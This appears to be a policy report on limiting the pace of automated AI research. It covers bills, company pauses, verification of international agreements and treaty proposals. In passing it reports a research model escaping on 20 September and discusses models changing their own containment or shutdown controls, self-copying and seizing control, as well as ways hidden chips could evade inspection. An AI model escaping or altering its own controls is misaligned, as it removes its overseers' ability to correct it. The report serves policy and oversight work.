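A company usually learns how capable a model is only after training it, so a law that limits the pace of improvement must specify what happens to a model that exceeds the limit. The law could let the company keep the model but forbid using it for research until the limit rises. The SAFE draft is better equipped to enforce such a limit than SB 27 because it provides for embedded government evaluators, though most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment.

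### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused part of its own research. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. After a research model escaped on 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

These pauses are useful evidence that a frontier developer can halt major work at short notice and restart it. They are weaker evidence about limiting the pace of research, because both were responses to security problems rather than attempts to slow AI progress. The September pause lasted 11 days. No American statute required either pause or set conditions for ending it.

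A compulsory halt would need a rule that inspectors can check quickly. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring a company to use its computing power only to serve outside customers with existing models, and to leave the rest idle. Any training run would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted from forbidden research. The example developer would have to find customers for 65% of its computing power or leave it idle.

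Even during a halt, engineers could go on making existing models cheaper to run, and a company that expected the halt could generate large amounts of training data beforehand. An emergency order should therefore come with little warning. It should also state what the company must fix before restarting, or the halt could continue after the danger has passed.

### Bans, moratoriums and conditional pacing

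| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | Growth in capabilities, if CAISI sets a limit | As long as CAISI keeps the limit |
| IFP's conditional pacing | Automated research that crosses a risk threshold | While the risk remains |
| SB 11 (California bill) | Development of self-improving AI | Temporarily |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Ro Khanna) | Models that improve themselves or change their own goals or controls | Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves |
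| Bernie Sanders's federal bill | Superintelligence | Permanently |

Mowshowitz describes SB 11 as an outright moratorium. SB 11 appears to be the bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney that The San Francisco Focal describes as a temporary pause on recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the senators' package would also require plans for shutting down unsafe AI in an emergency.

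Representative Ro Khanna's plan goes further. As described in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), a new federal agency would license both the training and the deployment of models, and employees who disabled kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties. Stan relies on CNBC's report of a summary that Khanna provided. Khanna consulted AI safety organisations, including METR, but did not base the bill on what AI executives wanted.

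The most severe proposal is Sanders's bill to ban AI "superintelligence," which would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026).

The effect of a ban on self-improvement depends heavily on how it defines the term. A narrow definition would let every company continue by keeping one employee involved, while a broad one would stop ordinary coding assistance. Khanna's clause about models that change their own containment or shutdown controls is much easier to enforce, because inspectors can look for such changes in logs. The criminal penalties would need an exception for authorised tests, since staff sometimes have to switch off one safeguard to find out whether another works.

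IFP proposes conditional pacing, which would restrict research only after evidence of danger appeared. CAISI would develop thresholds for risky automated research and "if-then" commitments that specify what happens when a company crosses one. The company would then move computing power and staff into safety research, stronger defences for society, or wider use of existing AI. IFP does not think the present level of automation justifies these restrictions, but it wants the plan ready, including measures to keep the companies commercially viable.

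Suppose the example developer crossed a threshold and moved a third of its research computing power to safety work and customers in equal parts. Safety's share would triple from 5% to 15%, and customers' would rise from 35% to 45%. The cut in research would be the same as under a 40% cap, but the developer would not have to make it until there was a sign of danger.

The disadvantage is that the sign may come late, as the disagreement between Anthropic and METR over Anthropic's own threshold suggests. IFP also writes of "incentivizing" companies to move their resources, but incentives might not persuade a company that was ahead of its rivals. Conditional pacing would be more dependable with a legal duty to act once an outside evaluator finds that a company has crossed the threshold.

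### Is the extra time worth the cost?

The clearest drawback of limiting the pace of research is delay. More advanced AI could bring new medicines and faster economic growth, and some people will die of diseases that it might have cured sooner. IFP replies that AI could still improve much faster under such limits than it does today, and that the computing power taken from research would let more people use existing models. SB 27 would produce some of this benefit, since a company could use the freed chips to serve customers. But wider use of existing models can't fully make up for the delay in getting better ones.

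The most serious objection to limiting the pace is that the United States would lose ground to China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. If American companies worked under the example developer's cap and lag for a year, they would make about five and a half months of progress, while Chinese companies at their old pace would make 12. The US lead, which IFP estimates at eight months, would shrink to about a month and a half.

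The real loss would probably be smaller. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers, who learn partly from American models and methods. Nobody knows by how much, and the effect would weaken as China developed more of its own methods. A long slowdown is therefore a gamble unless [other countries join it](#), but a slowdown of a few months would leave most of the lead intact.

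Companies could also avoid limits by moving. A start-up could relocate to another state or country in weeks, and a large developer could run its experiments in data centres abroad. Moving a whole frontier laboratory would be harder, because it would need to move its researchers and find power for hundreds of thousands of chips. A federal law would at least stop companies from avoiding limits by moving to another state. IFP thinks the threat of legal action could already be enough to enforce limits within the United States, without new technology for monitoring data centres.

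The benefit of slowing down depends on what people do with the time. A year would be long enough to train evaluators, test monitoring systems and let Congress pass a law. The year would achieve much less if the example developer still put only 5% of its computing power into safety, which is a good reason to combine any limit on research with a safety minimum.

Doing nothing also carries a political risk. IFP warns that if a serious accident happens before governments have a plan, the public may demand a cruder measure, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would hold back medical and commercial uses of AI along with the dangerous research.

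On balance, a deployment lag covering models of every size is the best limit to try first. It does little harm if the fear of runaway research proves wrong, and it doesn't favour companies with more customers. A cap is more useful in reserve, for when research is already moving too fast for a lag to be enough. The case for an immediate moratorium is weaker, because legislators would be stopping research they cannot yet define to prevent an acceleration whose size is still uncertain.

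Any of these tools would give officials power over some of the world's most valuable companies. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power applies to everyone. SB 27's fixed cap and lag would be fairly safe from such misuse, but the emergency services office's wider powers would need more safeguards. Legislators could borrow those in the July FRONTIER bill, such as stated reasons, court review and an expiry date, and require the office to apply each limit to all comparable developers.

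## Reaching and checking agreements between countries

If only one country limits automated research, its companies slow down while foreign rivals carry on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that governments might therefore refuse to bind their companies unless they can see other countries doing the same. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so. They think verification, meaning ways for states to check one another's compliance, can make cooperation possible. Late in the Cold War, for example, new methods of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

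AI has no comparable methods yet. IFP expects that an agreement reached today would need crude measures, such as mass inspections or closing data centres, so an attempt to pace research could turn into a complete pause. A deal between the United States and China would also need other countries' help, because American and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

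### Why automated research is hard to see

A large training run occupies a huge number of chips for months. Research agents are less conspicuous because they run a finished model, as a service for customers does. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that power readings may distinguish developing a model from running one, but are too coarse to show much more. A data centre running research agents could therefore look like one serving paying customers.

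The results are also easy to hide. A better training method may be a few pages of code, which a company can copy in seconds. Inspectors cannot count algorithms as they count missiles, so most proposals for checking compliance focus on chips.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The example developer's small research model is near the bottom of that range, since 2,500 chips could train it in about three months. If inspectors can account for the use of the 160,000 chips that trained the flagship to within 1%, the other 1,600 chips could secretly train a new research model every five months. With a 5% margin of error, 8,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough to train one a month.

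Better algorithms would make cheating easier every year. IFP says training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, 1,600 chips could match today's flagship two years from now. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They think verification is better suited to watching the frontier while countries prepare defences.

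### What inspectors would have to check

In the system that Baker and colleagues propose, companies would first declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would then need to confirm four things:

- The declared work took place as described.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A country that wanted to cheat would fake whichever of these was easiest, so even excellent monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if nobody looked for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each cover all four points: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If one layer failed, the others might still catch the violation. The table includes these layers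 and some supporting methods.

| Method | What it could reveal about research | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Where chips are and what their owners say they do | Simple for locations; declaring use safely needs new technology | Locations; also code and models if companies declare use |
| Chip tracking | Large numbers of chips missing from the declarations | Easier for new chips than for those already sold | Who owns the chips, and where |
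| Records made by chips | Which model, code and data a chip ran | Early versions exist but are probably hackable | Few if the chips are secure; weights and code if they aren't |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Data passing through the tap |
| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain unsolved | Code and models used in the repeated calculations |
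| On-site inspections | Hidden rooms, missing chips and tampering | Familiar from nuclear arms control | Whatever inspectors see |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | What a project is for, and any orders to conceal it | Close to ready | Anything staff disclose beyond the agreed questions |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and projects | In use now | Whatever spies obtain |

### Measuring what the chips do

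Chips could sign a digital certificate for each job, recording the model, code and data they used. These certificates would reveal the most about research, but the chips would have to resist tampering by their owners. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such security features, counting both its own and those of its rival AMD. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

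Separate devices avoid some of this expense because technicians can add them to existing data centres. A network tap would log a random sample of the data that chips exchange. Alternatively, inspectors could rerun random parts of the declared work on a computing cluster that both countries guard. They could then use power readings to check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity. The country under inspection would control what information left the cluster, and the inspecting country would supply and run the machines.

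Chip records and network taps matter most for automated research. Baker and colleagues think these two layers might detect even small-scale use of a frontier model, because they show the code and data involved. Such use could fall within a power sensor's margin of error, and might involve too few people for interviews to reveal it. But both layers also need some of the most difficult engineering.

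Even with a perfect record, an inspector who saw an agent writing code would still have to decide whether the code was AI research or ordinary software. IFP describes an idea in which a trusted AI system would examine the confidential records, report only whether the company broke the agreement, and then lose its memory of them. Both countries would have to trust that system, which would be difficult if either had built it.

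### Relying on people and spies

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new hardware, so countries could start them soonest. Inspectors would meet employees regularly and in private, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. The inspectors would ask only questions that both sides had agreed on. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models.

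Automation removes some of those witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could undo this training, but whoever did so would know about the violation and might report it.

Intelligence agencies can investigate another country without its consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, and IFP wants American agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track nuclear material. But other countries may find such evidence hard to check, since agencies rarely want to reveal their sources.

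### Building the tools before a crisis

Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not reliably verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that companies can spread training across many small sites. Their scheme would need special devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Harack (2026) later argues in *AI Verification* that such tools need not expose the secrets of states or companies.

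That effort has barely started. By IFP's optimistic estimate, about 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to set goals, fund research and advise diplomats. One of its first jobs would be to provide hardware that researchers can take apart and attack. A single advanced rack costs more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. A $50 million cluster would cost about as much as the example developer spends on research in three days.

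The consortium would also run a contest in which teams received small clusters and signed mock agreements. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. Later, the consortium would coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre and invite intelligence agencies to look for ways to cheat. The contest is a particularly good idea because inventors tend to miss weaknesses in their own designs.

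China might refuse to install verification devices designed by an American consortium, because they could also be used for spying. Baker and colleagues recommend that countries use identical, simple devices that both sides have inspected, and perhaps develop them together. IFP wants American and Chinese officials to begin discussing which technologies they would accept. If they wait until the tools are finished, the tools may need redesigning.

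### Sharing warnings and agreeing on guidelines

The least demanding form of cooperation is to exchange information about incidents and early signs of rapid progress, which Chan and colleagues recommend to reduce the risk of conflict. But a government can share only what it knows, and OpenAI itself did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July. A government might also hide a sudden advance for fear that a rival would try to stop it. Sharing information therefore works better for accidents than for research breakthroughs.

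Common guidelines could go further, for instance by setting out how much human oversight automated research needs. American and Chinese companies set a precedent by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. IFP also wants national AI institutes in other countries to take part. Because guidelines are voluntary, they are easy to accept, but a company under pressure can ignore them.

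### A treaty to slow AI development

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also called "Plan A", a detailed scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree on a treaty to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which gives researchers time to learn how to control it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, change would still be very fast, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

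Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban on research that hinders verification would presumably cover much more efficient training methods, which would let violators use fewer chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

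Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger is not enough to produce an agreement. The United States and China would still have to decide who keeps the technological lead, who inspects sites linked to the military, and how to divide the economic gains. This objection is strong because a treaty that froze both countries' computing power at present levels would require China to accept a permanent tenfold disadvantage, while a treaty that let China catch up would require the United States to give up its lead.

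A treaty would also need ways to respond to violations. Baker and colleagues list responses ranging from requests for clarification to sanctions and even attacks. The milder responses matter because much of the evidence would be ambiguous, and a government that treated every unexplained power reading as cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

### Deterrence by threat

Countries might restrain each other without any treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could produce an overwhelming advantage. Knowing this, each state would hesitate to race ahead. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

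The main objection is that threats could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours some use of deterrence, points out that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects were well protected against hacking and other sabotage, because missile strikes would then be the only credible threat. The strong security that companies need to protect their weights could therefore make this kind of deterrence more dangerous.

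Automated research makes the problem worse because it is hard to observe. A state might attack a data centre that was only serving customers, or miss the real project. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments at least make clear whether and how they would try to deter a rival from expanding automated research. That would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but a government that announced a threshold might feel obliged to act when a rival crossed it.

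### What governments have agreed so far

No country has accepted a binding international limit on automated AI research. The main initiatives of late 2026 are broader, and it is often unclear whether they cover this research.

| Initiative | Who is behind it | What it provides or requests | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September | The two governments | Talks on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | Could come under "super intelligence" |
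| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission | Testing, shared incident reports and a possible international institution | Not mentioned |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | Could come under incident alerts |
| Shenzhen talks, 19 November | Presidents Trump and Xi | "Minimum guardrails" | Unclear |
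| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | António Guterres | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight | Could come under AI risks in general |

After Xi visited the White House in September, the two governments announced the dialogue and incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected a meeting of the dialogue by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed the subject again in Shenzhen but did not go into a definition. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before they met.

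US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

The leaders' statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for compulsory testing before deployment. If "deployment" means public release, a model used only for in-house research would not be tested. The statement also asks UN members to consider an institution that could "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. The institution could cover automated research if one of the thresholds measured it. Neither the United States nor China appears on the list of signatories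 that Finland's president published.

Both countries are also missing from the Paris Call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so it adds little to what the three signatories had already promised.

Brakel (2026), in *Statement*, reports that in September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Türk can influence governments but has no power over AI companies. Brakel, the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, supports Türk's request and wants governments to invest in verification hardware for a deal between the United States and China.

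### China's position

Xi has publicly asked for more international coordination on AI than Trump has. In Washington in September, Xi called for safeguards and human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi again urged the two countries to work together on AI safety, and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. China gives up little by calling for coordination while it is behind, since any slowdown would hold back the leading country more.

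China's rules have a gap like the one in Western laws. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it publicly, so a research model kept in-house would fall outside them. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee acknowledged in a voluntary safety framework the risk of AI systems copying themselves, acquiring outside resources and trying to take control from people. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that lawmakers in both China and the United States appeared to be retreating from ambitious regulation for fear of falling behind.

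China's emphasis on human control could still be a starting point for an agreement. If both governments accept that people must take part in military decisions made with AI, they might also agree that a person must approve each successor model. Their companies could adopt that rule without revealing their training methods. Comprehension audits could check whether the approvals were more than a formality.
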